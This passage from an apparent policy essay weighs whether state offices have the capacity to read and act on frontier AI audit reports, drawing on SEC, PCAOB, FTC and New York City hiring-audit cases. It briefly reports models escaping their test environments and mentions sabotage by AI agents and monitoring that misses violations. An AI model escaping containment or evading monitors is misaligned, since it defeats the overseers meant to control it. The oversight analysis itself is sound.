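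The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Improved Documentation and Guidance Can Help Strengthen Corporation Finance's Disclosure Review Program* (2025) reports that just under 300 employees cover more than 7,400 companies. In two years, they completed 6,695 reviews of annual reports and 3,352 reviews of other filings, such as those for mergers and share sales. That is about 17 reviews per employee per year, or two to three working weeks of staff time per review. Colorado's reviewers of local government audits have only a few hours for each.

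Researchers can study the effect of SEC review by looking at what happens when its staff are busy, since they can't ask the SEC to stop reading some companies' reports. *How Busyness Influences SEC Compliance Activities* (Gunny and Hermis, 2019) uses the fact that about 71% of companies end their financial year in December, so their annual reports arrive together. It covers 26,620 annual reports from 2005 to 2013, of which 28% drew a comment letter.

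They first had to solve a problem that would also affect outsiders trying to judge an AI office. The SEC publishes its letters but not a list of the companies it reviewed, so a company without a letter may have passed its review or never had one. The chance of receiving a letter is the product of two others:

P(letter) = P(review) × P(letter | review)

A letter rate of 28% could mean that staff reviewed every report and questioned 28% of them, or that they reviewed 40% and questioned 70% of those. Gunny and Hermis estimated the chance of review and the chance of a letter after review separately, using factors such as a company's size and recent corrections to its accounts to help predict whether staff had reviewed it. In the raw figures, December companies received more letters than others, apparently because many of them are large and large companies attract more attention. After adjusting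 for this, Gunny and Hermis found that a December company was about 1.6 percentage points less likely to receive a letter.

Letters also took longer to arrive in the busy season, though staff seemed to give priority to large companies. The average for the whole year was 152 days after filing. But letters to December companies were more likely to concern revenue, a common subject of accounting trouble, or to lead a company to correct its accounts, which suggests that staff dropped minor questions and kept the important ones.

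Gunny and Hermis also looked for serious problems that busy staff had missed. Among companies that the SEC had probably reviewed, they counted later corrections to accounts that had not resulted from an SEC letter. Such corrections were no more common for December companies. The result is reassuring but not conclusive, because the study could count an error only if somebody later found it and the company corrected its accounts.

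Ege, Glenn and Robinson (2020), in *Unexpected SEC Resource Constraints and Comment Letter Quality*, examined periods when the SEC received unusually many filings for new share listings and acquisitions. These filings arrive in waves that are hard to predict, and SEC staff have to handle them as well as annual reports. During the waves, the SEC's letters to companies about their annual reports were of lower quality, judged by the work behind them, their contents and the companies' responses. In the quarter after such a letter was resolved, investors also seemed less well informed, and share prices reacted less to news about profits.

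The two studies can both be right, because the SEC can plan for December reports but not for a sudden boom in mergers. A former employee told Gunny and Hermis that its offices hire temporary staff for the December season. But merger booms tend to coincide with unusual markets, which might themselves affect what investors know, so it is harder to attribute Ege and colleagues' share-price results to tired reviewers. A major incident could have the same effect on an AI office as a merger boom has on the SEC if the staff who read audits also had to investigate the incident.

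Neither study compares some review with none. They suggest that the quality of a review depends on how much time officials have, and that experienced staff can partly make up for a lack of time by choosing well what to review. The inspector general found that the SEC often couldn't show how it made these choices. Only one of nine offices consistently recorded why its staff picked a company for a review beyond the legal minimum. In a sample of 43 reviews of annual reports, staff recorded the scope in only about 40%. The missing records could become a bigger problem as experienced people leave. Between February and August 2025, 27 of the programme's 299 employees left or agreed to leave.

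Review can also harm companies by delaying them. George Mason University's *Is the SEC slow-releasing market-moving information?* (2026) describes research on listed companies that sell new shares. SEC staff selected fewer than 20% of these sales for review, mainly those by smaller companies and companies that had received comment letters before. When review kept companies from raising money in time, they invested less. A yearly AI audit wouldn't cause this kind of delay if the developer could keep working while officials read the report, but a rule requiring approval before each new model would.

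### Inspecting the auditors

The SEC's reviewers read a company's filings, while the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) checks the auditor's work behind them. PCAOB inspectors examine the working papers from selected audits and question the auditors. They inspect the largest audit firms every year and most others at least once every three years.

The board also oversees foreign firms that audit companies listed in the United States, but some governments, including China's, kept its inspectors out for years. Phillip Lamoreaux's *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016) compared foreign auditors that the board could inspect with those it couldn't. The auditors it could inspect warned more often that a client might go out of business and reported more serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients' profits also showed fewer signs of manipulation.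 This is some of the best evidence that the prospect of an inspection makes auditors more careful. But the study wasn't an experiment, and countries that admit American inspectors may differ from the others in ways that also affect audits.

Nemit Shroff found in *Real Effects of PCAOB International Inspections* (2020) that companies outside the United States raised more money and invested more after the PCAOB had inspected their auditors. Lenders and investors apparently trusted the accounts more. The study didn't test whether the accounts were right, so that trust could have been misplaced. But it suggests that review can make an audit report more useful to people who have never seen the working papers. Insurers and investors who read a redacted AI audit would be in that position.

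In both studies, inspectors could open the auditor's files, so the studies are weak evidence for what review changes when an office can read only the finished report, as in Illinois.

Inspection results can also be hard to interpret. The board's best-known measure is the share of inspected audits in which the firm hadn't gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. That share fell so sharply for the largest firms between the 2024 and 2025 inspection cycles that CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) called their performance astonishing. The firms may have become much better at auditing, or the inspectors may have become less demanding. Someone would have to recheck a sample of the same audits to find out, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat.

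### BF Borgers

In May 2024, the SEC shut down the audit firm BF Borgers. Between January 2021 and June 2023, 369 companies had relied on the firm's audits or reviews in more than 1,500 filings. According to the SEC (2024), at least 75% of those filings included work that fell short of professional standards.

Staff at BF Borgers had copied working papers from earlier audits and changed the dates. They recorded planning meetings that never took place and approvals from the partner in charge and a second reviewer, neither of whom had reviewed the work. In more than 500 filings, the firm falsely stated that its audits met the board's standards. The firm agreed to pay $12 million and its owner, Benjamin Borgers, $2 million, without admitting or denying the findings. Both accepted permanent bans from practising before the SEC as accountants, so the firm's clients had to find new auditors.

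The filings looked normal when the SEC accepted them, just as the clearinghouse for federal grant audits accepted many reports that later proved unacceptable. SEC staff probably also reviewed some of these companies' annual reports, since they have to look at each company every three years. But an annual report contains the auditor's opinion and not the working papers, so even an excellent desk review could have missed the copying.

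In 2022, the oversight board's inspectors reviewed 11 of the firm's audits and found serious deficiencies in all of them, according to Accounting Today's *SEC shuts down auditor BF Borgers*. The board's report (PCAOB, 2022) is dated 22 December, more than 16 months before the SEC's ban. The misconduct in the SEC's case continued for about six months after the report. In its announcement, the SEC credited its own staff and didn't mention the inspection, so it is unclear how far the board's work contributed to the case.

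A lack of review was therefore only part of the cause. Inspectors found the bad audits, but BF Borgers could keep signing new ones until the SEC acted. Clients' choices probably contributed too. The firm took on more new SEC audit clients than any other in 2021, and a firm that copies its working papers can presumably charge less than one that does the work. The standard was clear, since no accountant could think copying last year's papers was acceptable.

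The lesson for AI from this case is that an office that finds an auditor's work worthless has to warn everyone who relies on that auditor and stop the firm from producing more audits. The Illinois AI act gives the state no way to stop such a firm.

### Facebook's privacy assessments

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, has used outside assessors to supervise technology companies since long before the AI laws. Its privacy settlements often require the company to hire an assessor for many years. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012, after the FTC accused it of telling users they could keep information private and then letting others see it. The order required an assessment of Facebook's privacy programme every two years for 20 years.

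The order required Facebook to send the FTC its initial assessment, keep the later ones, and produce them within ten days if the agency asked. Facebook hired the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC).

PwC assessed Facebook's privacy controls for the two years to February 2017 and concluded that they were working effectively enough to give reasonable assurance that users' information was protected. During those two years, Facebook learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained Facebook users' data through a personality quiz. Newspapers revealed how serious this was in March 2018, and Facebook later estimated that the leak might have affected up to 87 million people.

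Chris Hoofnagle, a law professor at Berkeley, had already explained the underlying weakness in *Assessing the Federal Trade Commission's Privacy Assessments* (2016). The company could largely define its own standard, and the assessor then certified that the company had met it. Journalists and officials often called these assessments audits, but to an accountant, an audit applies an outside standard. Europe's platform audits have a similar weakness.

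*Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders* (2018), by the lawyer Megan Gray, examined the published assessments and found that assessors relied heavily on what managers told them. A company would declare its privacy programme adequate, and the assessor would confirm that the declaration was fair, often with little explanation of what anyone had tested. Officials who read such a report therefore learned mainly the company's own opinion of its programme.

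The weak standard seems to have been the main reason Facebook passed its assessment. Facebook also chose and paid PwC, which gave the firm a reason to be lenient, but even an independent assessor might have passed the company using the same criteria. A closer review of the assessment couldn't have revealed the Cambridge Analytica leak, but officials could have noticed how little testing it described and demanded more. The FTC had few people for such work. It told Congress in 2019 that about 40 of its employees worked on privacy and data security.

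In 2019, the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion and rewrote its privacy order for the company. The assessor must now gather facts, take samples and run tests, and may not rely primarily on statements by Facebook's managers. Facebook may not mislead the assessor, and the FTC can approve or remove the person who does the assessment. The assessor also reports every quarter to an independent privacy committee of Facebook's board.

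These changes address the standard of evidence and the conflict of interest, and they give the FTC more control over who does the assessment. In May 2023, the FTC proposed further restrictions on the company, by then called Meta, citing gaps and weaknesses that the new assessor had found in its privacy programme. The order changed so much at once that nobody can tell which change led to the more critical findings. The case does show that an assessor hired under a company's legal settlement can produce findings a regulator can use.

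The Illinois AI audit falls between the old system and the new one, because the auditor must describe her methods but the state can't remove her.

### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers software that employers use to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool in advance, but it doesn't have to send the audit to the city.

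The auditor's main task is to calculate an impact ratio for each sex and ethnic group, which is the group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the most often selected group. If a tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.40, or 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.2 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though it might be breaking anti-discrimination laws.

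The law also lets employers decide whether it applies to them. It covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, so an employer can conclude that its managers still make the real decisions and publish nothing. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues describe a search of 391 employers' websites for the required documents, which found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. They couldn't tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because a missing report could also mean that the employer used no such tool or had decided its tool was exempt.

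The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints. In December 2025, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published a review of its work. The department had received only two complaints about hiring tools in two years. That isn't surprising, since rejected applicants may never learn that software was involved, and those who do may struggle to report it. 75% of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's helpline didn't reach the right place.

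The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. These were not proven, and some employers might have had a good explanation. But because both groups reviewed the same companies under the same law, the gap is unusually direct evidence that the quality of a review affects what it finds.

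Missing or superficial review was thus a large part of the problem. Much of the necessary work was simple, such as checking a website for a document, and required no knowledge of how the software worked. The weak standard also mattered, because employers could decide for themselves that the law didn't require them to have an audit, and no audit result counted as a failure. Conflicts of interest probably mattered less. Employers or software vendors pay the auditors and may influence which data they use, but once the data are chosen, auditors have little room to be lenient in the calculation.

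If employers had been required to file their audits, the city would have known which ones had complied. To find those that hadn't, the department would also have needed to know which employers used the software, perhaps by requiring every large employer to declare whether it did. Even then, better enforcement would have produced more audits but not necessarily fairer hiring, because the law doesn't require employers to act on a bad result.

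## Whether filing is worthwhile without reviewing capacity

New York City never collected its hiring audits, so officials struggled to tell which employers had done one. Illinois will collect its AI audits from 2028 but may not read them. Receiving a few files a year costs a state almost nothing, so the filing rule could be worth having even if it achieves little. But it could also do harm, because developers may hire worse auditors if nobody reads the audits, and the public may assume that the state is reviewing them.

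### What filing can achieve without an official reader

Outsiders may read audit reports that officials don't. Albert and Zornetta each studied all 19 of the first European platform audits and found that auditors had often tested very little. Even *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025), a critique of California's law, accepts that SB 53 lets the public and independent experts criticise company practices.

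Outside readers in Illinois will have a harder time because they will see only what the developer hasn't redacted. Few people could judge the remaining text, and many of them work for a developer or for an evaluator that depends on a developer for access. Stanford Law School's *California's “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) rates SB 53's transparency as only partial, because the law produces plenty of disclosure but no check on whether readers understand it. An outsider who spots a violation in Illinois can't sue under the Illinois act. She can report a suspected incident to the state, but the text from the Illinois General Assembly doesn't require officials to review incident reports from the public.

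The ban on false statements may keep developers honest even if no official reads the report at first. Suppose Alder, the hypothetical developer, publishes a summary of its audit that claims full compliance, although the auditor found that a risk assessment was late. If an employee leaks the finding two years later, the attorney general can sue over the summary. However, the proof may be in the part Alder redacted, and the act excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. The threat of a lawsuit probably deters lies about dates more than optimistic claims about biological risk, which only an expert could show to be false.

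An audit can also change a company from the inside. A safety researcher at Alder unsuccessfully asked managers to withdraw a model. The auditor's finding gives her a better chance next time. Redaction doesn't weaken this effect, because Alder's managers and directors can read the full text. Illinois also requires large developers to give safety staff an anonymous internal channel for reporting dangers and violations. The company must send monthly updates to anyone who reports a concern, and must normally share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter.

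Managers will take a finding less seriously once they learn that nobody outside the company ever asks about it. Recipients of federal grants had to file a plan to address every finding, yet some findings went unresolved for six years or more.

Scrutiny from readers, lawsuits and internal pressure mostly depend on the audit and its publication, so they would continue even if the state lost its copy. Filing adds a dated record outside the company's control, which investigators can use after an accident to establish what the company knew and when. Illinois developers must also keep the unredacted version, so a court could later compare it with the filed copy. But such a record is useful mainly after something has gone wrong, which is a serious limitation in a law about disasters that could hurt more than 50 people.

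*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie report on SB 53 by Singer and colleagues, offers a further reason to collect documents. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which lawmakers who act too early may lock in bad policies, while those who wait leave people exposed to serious risks. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. An archive of audit reports could do the same, even if nobody read them until 2030. But the report defends an approach in which the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies then check the companies' claims, which an office that only stores reports does not do.

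### What can go wrong when nobody reads

Suppose two firms bid for Alder's audit. One would spend 2,000 hours and search the access logs, while the other would spend 200 hours, mostly talking to managers. If no reader can tell the two reports apart, the careful firm offers Alder little except a better chance of finding problems the attorney general could sue over. Careful firms then lose work or become less careful. In Gujarat, for example, factories paid auditors too little to cover the cost of taking real measurements.

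The comparison with Gujarat is imperfect because a frontier developer can easily afford a good audit, and its security staff and insurers may want one. Developers are probably more tempted by lenient auditors than by cheap ones. But if the report goes unread, a lenient auditor is as safe from scrutiny as a cheap one, since nobody will ask why she interviewed three managers and looked at no logs.

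Unread reports can also give false comfort, because "filed with the attorney general" sounds like approval. Officials could largely fix this by marking each report as received but not reviewed, much as California must state that registering an auditor is not an endorsement.

Legislators may also think they have solved the problem and lose interest in stronger rules. California's experience is some evidence against this. Governor Newsom said SB 53 "does a little, not enough", according to Americans for Responsible Innovation. About a year after signing it, he released proposals for compulsory verification. However, Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the proposals came after dozens of incidents in which models escaped their test environments. Without those incidents, the existing law might have seemed sufficient for longer.

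Filing is most harmful when it replaces publication. The public has no right to see the summaries of internal risks that developers send to California, so if officials don't read them, nobody outside the company may. Illinois audit reports will be on the developer's website, where others can read them even if officials don't.

### Deference and capture

An office that reads the reports may still be unable to challenge them. The European Commission was able to question X's audit because its own staff had tested X's advertising archive. Officials who can't run such tests have little basis for rejecting an expert's signed opinion, and over time the auditor may come to make the decisions that the law gave to the office.

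Developers can gain influence in much the same way. An official who doesn't understand a passage will probably call the developer's contact person, who will explain why the passage is no cause for concern. If this happens often enough, the office will come to see the risks as the company does, even if nobody acts in bad faith.

People also move between these organisations. Michael Chen, a contributor to *Trust but Verify*, began advising California's Office of Emergency Services in June 2026. According to *CCST Launches California AI Science Residency Program on Frontier AI Safety* (Friedrich, 2026), he previously worked at METR, where he advised leading developers on their risk frameworks and helped to review a developer's report on sabotage by AI agents. This experience prepares him very well to read audit reports, but he might also have to judge work by former colleagues, or a framework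 on which he once advised. Anyone equally qualified would probably have similar ties. A rule that staff step aside from such cases is sensible, but in a very small office it could leave nobody to read the report.

The risk of capture isn't a good argument for leaving reports unread, because a developer has no need to influence an office that never reads them. That risk grows when the office begins to review, so protections should be in place by then. The office could publish a log of its meetings with developers and keep a written record of why it dropped a concern. Illinois's fees seem less worrying. They fund the agency's work, but developers must pay them and so can't threaten to take their money elsewhere.

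### The chance of a penalty

A developer that breaks its own framework pays a penalty only if four things happen. The auditor has to find the breach and report it, and the office has to read the report and act on it. The chance of a penalty is the product of the four chances, each calculated on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened:

P(penalty) = P(find) × P(report) × P(read) × P(act)

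Nobody has measured these probabilities for AI audits. With illustrative values of 0.6, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.5, the overall chance is 4.2%. If the office always reads the report, the 0.2 becomes 1 and the overall chance rises to 21%. The table applies these two chances to a fine of $1 million, the most Illinois can impose for a first violation.

| Scenario | Chance of a penalty | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
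| Starting values | 4.2% | $42,000 |
| The auditor reports every breach she finds | 6% | $60,000 |
| The auditor finds every breach | 7% | $70,000 |
| The office acts on every breach it reads about | 8.4% | $84,000 |
| The office reads every report | 21% | $210,000 |

Reading makes the biggest difference here because it starts as the least likely of the four steps. In an office that already read 80% of its reports, reading the rest would raise the chance of a penalty only from 16.8% to 21%.

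The four chances also affect one another. An auditor who expects her report to be read may search harder, but in Illinois she may also soften her wording to protect her client. If the regulator were certain to read her report, and this cut the chance that she reports a breach from 0.7 to 0.4, the chance of a penalty would be 12% rather than 21%. Reading the report would still help unless the chance that she reports a breach fell to 0.14 or lower.

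Whistleblower tips can also lead to penalties. If there were an independent 5% chance that a tip led to one, the total chance of a penalty would rise from 4.2% to about 9%. Protecting whistleblowers is therefore an inexpensive partial substitute for reading the reports, although officials still have to investigate the tips. California's experts recommend extending protection to contractors and former employees, according to CalMatters.

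### Fines, publicity and orders to correct

These penalties are small for the companies involved. A developer with $500 million in yearly revenue, the minimum for a large developer in Illinois, takes in $210,000 in less than four hours.

Suppose Alder would have lost $2 million by keeping its staff off the new model for the 18 days until the risk assessment was finished. A $1 million fine, even if it were certain, wouldn't have made waiting worthwhile. Under the pending FRONTIER Act, Alder could be fined up to $18 million for the same 18 days. The expected penalty would then be $756,000 if the office read one report in five, which is less than the cost of waiting, and $3.78 million if it read them all, which is more. In this example, reading changes Alder's decision only if the fine is large enough. A state that pays for reviewers but keeps its fines low will get little deterrence from the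 fines alone.

Bad publicity can cost a company more than a fine, since customers and investors can respond to a finding whether or not anyone sues. An office can help by listing the developers whose auditors found material deviations and quoting the relevant passages. This would take an afternoon, but it requires someone who can identify those passages. Publicity is least effective when the developer has redacted the finding or the breach is too technical for a news story.

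An office that can order corrections can get a weak safeguard repaired without having to make the breach unprofitable. The same four steps come first, so guaranteeing that someone reads the report would again raise the chance of a result from 4.2% to 21%, but the result would now be a working safeguard. Suppose one developer a year has a weakness with a 0.4% chance of causing $1 billion in damage, for an expected loss of $4 million. Raising the chance of a repair by 16.8 percentage points is worth about $670,000, slightly more than California proposed to spend each year on two positions at its emergency office. All the inputs are guesses, but an estimate of the risk doesn't have to be extreme to justify paying a few people to read the reports.

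Illinois's act gives neither office an express power to order a repair, though the AI Office in Brussels has one. California's November proposals include a power to order an emergency shutdown, but officials would be reluctant to shut down a model over a late assessment or a monitoring tool that misses too much. For audit findings, it would be more useful if the office could set a deadline for the repair and require the auditor to confirm that the repair was made.

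### Staff and budgets

California has published the most detail. According to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026), the governor's budget proposed two positions and $618,000 a year for the Office of Emergency Services to carry out SB 53. The office has 1,914 positions in total. The same agenda includes a slightly larger item, three positions and $668,000 a year, to help cities and counties plan for rescuing pets in evacuations. The SB 53 money would fund ways to receive incident reports and confidential risk summaries, but the proposal doesn't mention analysing them. The cost analysis done while legislators were considering the bill left out this office because of late amendments.

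The Department of Justice, which can sue developers, would get eight positions and $2.2 million in the first year. The California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee (2026) also considered a request for one manager at the Department of Technology and a one-time $360,000 for temporary help and consultants. From January 2027, the Department of Technology must assess the risks of frontier models, consult experts and companies, review the law's definitions and report to the legislature every year. These were spring requests, though the California Assembly Budget Committee's *2026-27 Assembly Democratic Budget Plan* marked the emergency office's request for approval without changes.

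The state has also found expertise outside its payroll budget. The California Council on Science and Technology, which brings scientists into state government, placed Chen at the emergency office and another adviser, Justin Norman, at the Department of Technology. One such adviser may matter more to the emergency office than the two budgeted positions.

New York seems to have more money. Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ* puts the budget for its frontier AI law at $10.4 million, for computer systems and a supervisory team. At California's cost of $309,000 per position, that would pay for up to 33 people for a year if none of it were spent on computers. The state's new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) made its first full-time hire in September. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) identifies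 him as Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer and former head of compliance at an AI security company. He should be well placed to judge whether a developer followed its procedures, but the office will need other people to judge a test for dangerous biological knowledge.

Financial regulators with technology and cybersecurity experience were already working on the law, and DIGIT planned to hire more staff, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. The state attorney general announced a separate AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

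Information about the other offices is older or missing. In 2025 the European Commission said the AI Office had more than 125 staff, but the Office also funds research and promotes the use of AI, so the number who supervise models is much smaller. In 2024 Congress provided up to $10 million for the American institute that has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Britain's AI Security Institute grew out of a task force that started in 2023 with £100 million. Both institutes test models and employ the kind of specialists that state offices lack, but neither is required to read Illinois's audits.

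| Office | Staff or money | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| California Office of Emergency Services | 2 positions, $618,000 a year (proposed) | Receive incident reports and risk summaries |
| California Department of Justice | 8 positions, $2.2 million in the first year (proposed) | Enforce SB 53 |
| California Department of Technology | 1 position and $360,000 once (proposed) | Assess risks, review definitions, report yearly |
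| New York's DIGIT office | $10.4 million for carrying out the law | Register developers, handle incident and risk reports |
| Illinois emergency management agency | None announced by early December 2026 | Receive audit reports, review incident reports |
| EU AI Office | More than 125 staff in 2025, for all its work | Supervise general-purpose models |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Up to $10 million in 2024 | Test models |
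| UK AI Security Institute | £100 million at its start in 2023 | Test models and research safeguards |

### Few reports, difficult to judge

If six developers each filed a 200-page audit report, an official who read 20 pages an hour would finish them all in 60 hours, or a week and a half. An AI office therefore can't plausibly blame a lack of reading time for failing to review them. By comparison, the 40,000 federal grant audits filed each year would take 80,000 hours to read at Colorado's pace of about two hours each, a year's work for roughly 44 people.

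Understanding the reports takes much longer. Suppose the auditor writes that Alder's monitoring software caught 91 of 100 planted violations. The official has to know whether those violations resembled what a capable model would try. A low score on a test of dangerous abilities may mean the model is harmless, or that the testers gave up too soon. Most careful readers wouldn't know which follow-up question to ask.

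METR's assessment of Anthropic took two and a half people eleven weeks. Repeating it at six developers every year would take about three and a half full-time staff, which even a small state could pay for. Computing costs more. METR used $400,000 worth at OpenAI, nearly two-thirds of the yearly budget proposed for California's emergency office. METR got it free, but a regulator that depends on such favours has a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

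Expert reviewers also need access to the evidence. Even an expert evaluator hired by Illinois would start with the same redacted file that any journalist can download. A legislature that funds more staff will therefore get more for its money if it also gives them the right to see the evidence.

The offices will compete with auditors for the same few people. When the Illinois legislature passed the act in May 2026, MultiState estimated that the field had about a year and a half to build the expertise the audits would need, and about 13 months of that remain. If an office starts hiring in late 2028, when the first reports may arrive, the audit firms could already have hired the best candidates.

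Singer and colleagues conclude that California will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". They stress that early choices, including which companies the law covers, how detailed frameworks must be and how officials sort incident reports, will shape the system for years. The level of detail affects reviewing capacity because a generalist can check part of a framework that gives numbers and dates, whereas one full of phrases like "as appropriate" needs an expert for almost every sentence. Requiring clearer frameworks may be the cheapest way to make a small office more capable.

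### Ways to build capacity

It makes little sense for a regulator to sample which AI audit reports to read, because it can read them all. If it picked two of six developers at random each year, a given developer would have about a 30% chance of escaping review for three years. Sampling works better within a report. Suppose an auditor tested 50 controls and got five of them wrong. A regulator that repeated ten of the tests at random would have a 69% chance of catching at least one error. The auditor wouldn't know which tests the regulator would repeat, so she would have a reason to do all 50 properly. The regulator would need access to the developer's systems, or someone with access who could repeat the tests for it.

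**Risk-based triage** means spending most of the effort where the danger is greatest. Some warning signs can be spotted without technical knowledge, such as a new auditor, heavier redactions than last year, or a report that covers fewer models than the company released. A clerk could look for these and pass the reports that have them to a specialist. This approach has the same weakness as Louisiana's sorting of local audits, since a skilled writer can produce a report with no warning signs. Also checking a few reports at random would make the sorting harder to game.

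**Shared reviewers** would suit the states well. California, New York and Illinois regulate nearly the same companies under very similar laws, and each is trying to hire people who are hard to find. At California's cost per position, a joint team of eight would cost about $2.5 million a year. Split among six developers, that is about $412,000 each, or 0.08% of the revenue of the smallest company the laws count as large. The three states could start with published documents, because confidential ones are harder to share. Illinois, for example, restricts reports on internal use to staff with a specific need to know, and its act doesn't expressly allow officials to send unredacted audit reports to other governments.

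A university could also host the team. New York has launched a $55 million AI research centre at Binghamton University, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), though the state hasn't announced any role for it in reviewing reports. A mistake or conflict of interest in a shared team would affect all three states, so each state should keep someone who can question the team's conclusions.

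**Inspecting auditors instead of reports** has the best evidence, because studies of the American accounting board suggest that auditors work more carefully when inspectors can open their files. One inspection can also improve the audits of several developers. California is closest to this model because it has a register of auditors, but its agency can demand documents only after someone reports misconduct. Routine inspections would require a new power, and in Illinois they would also require a rule that auditors keep proper working papers.

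**AI-assisted reading** is the option most likely to improve quickly. A model could compare this year's report with last year's, list every promise in the framework that the auditor never mentions, and explain an unfamiliar test to a generalist. Illinois has made this a little easier by requiring the risk summaries that large developers publish with new models to be machine-readable. However, METR found its AI agents often unreliable when they analysed records at OpenAI, so a person would have to check anything important. The best models also come from the companies under review, which creates a conflict of interest. An office could compare the answers of several companies' models, or run an open model on its own computers when a report is confidential.

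A developer or its auditor could also run a draft through the same models and reword it until nothing was flagged. The office would then need other evidence, such as working papers or a repeated test, to find out whether Alder had fixed the problem or only reworded the report.
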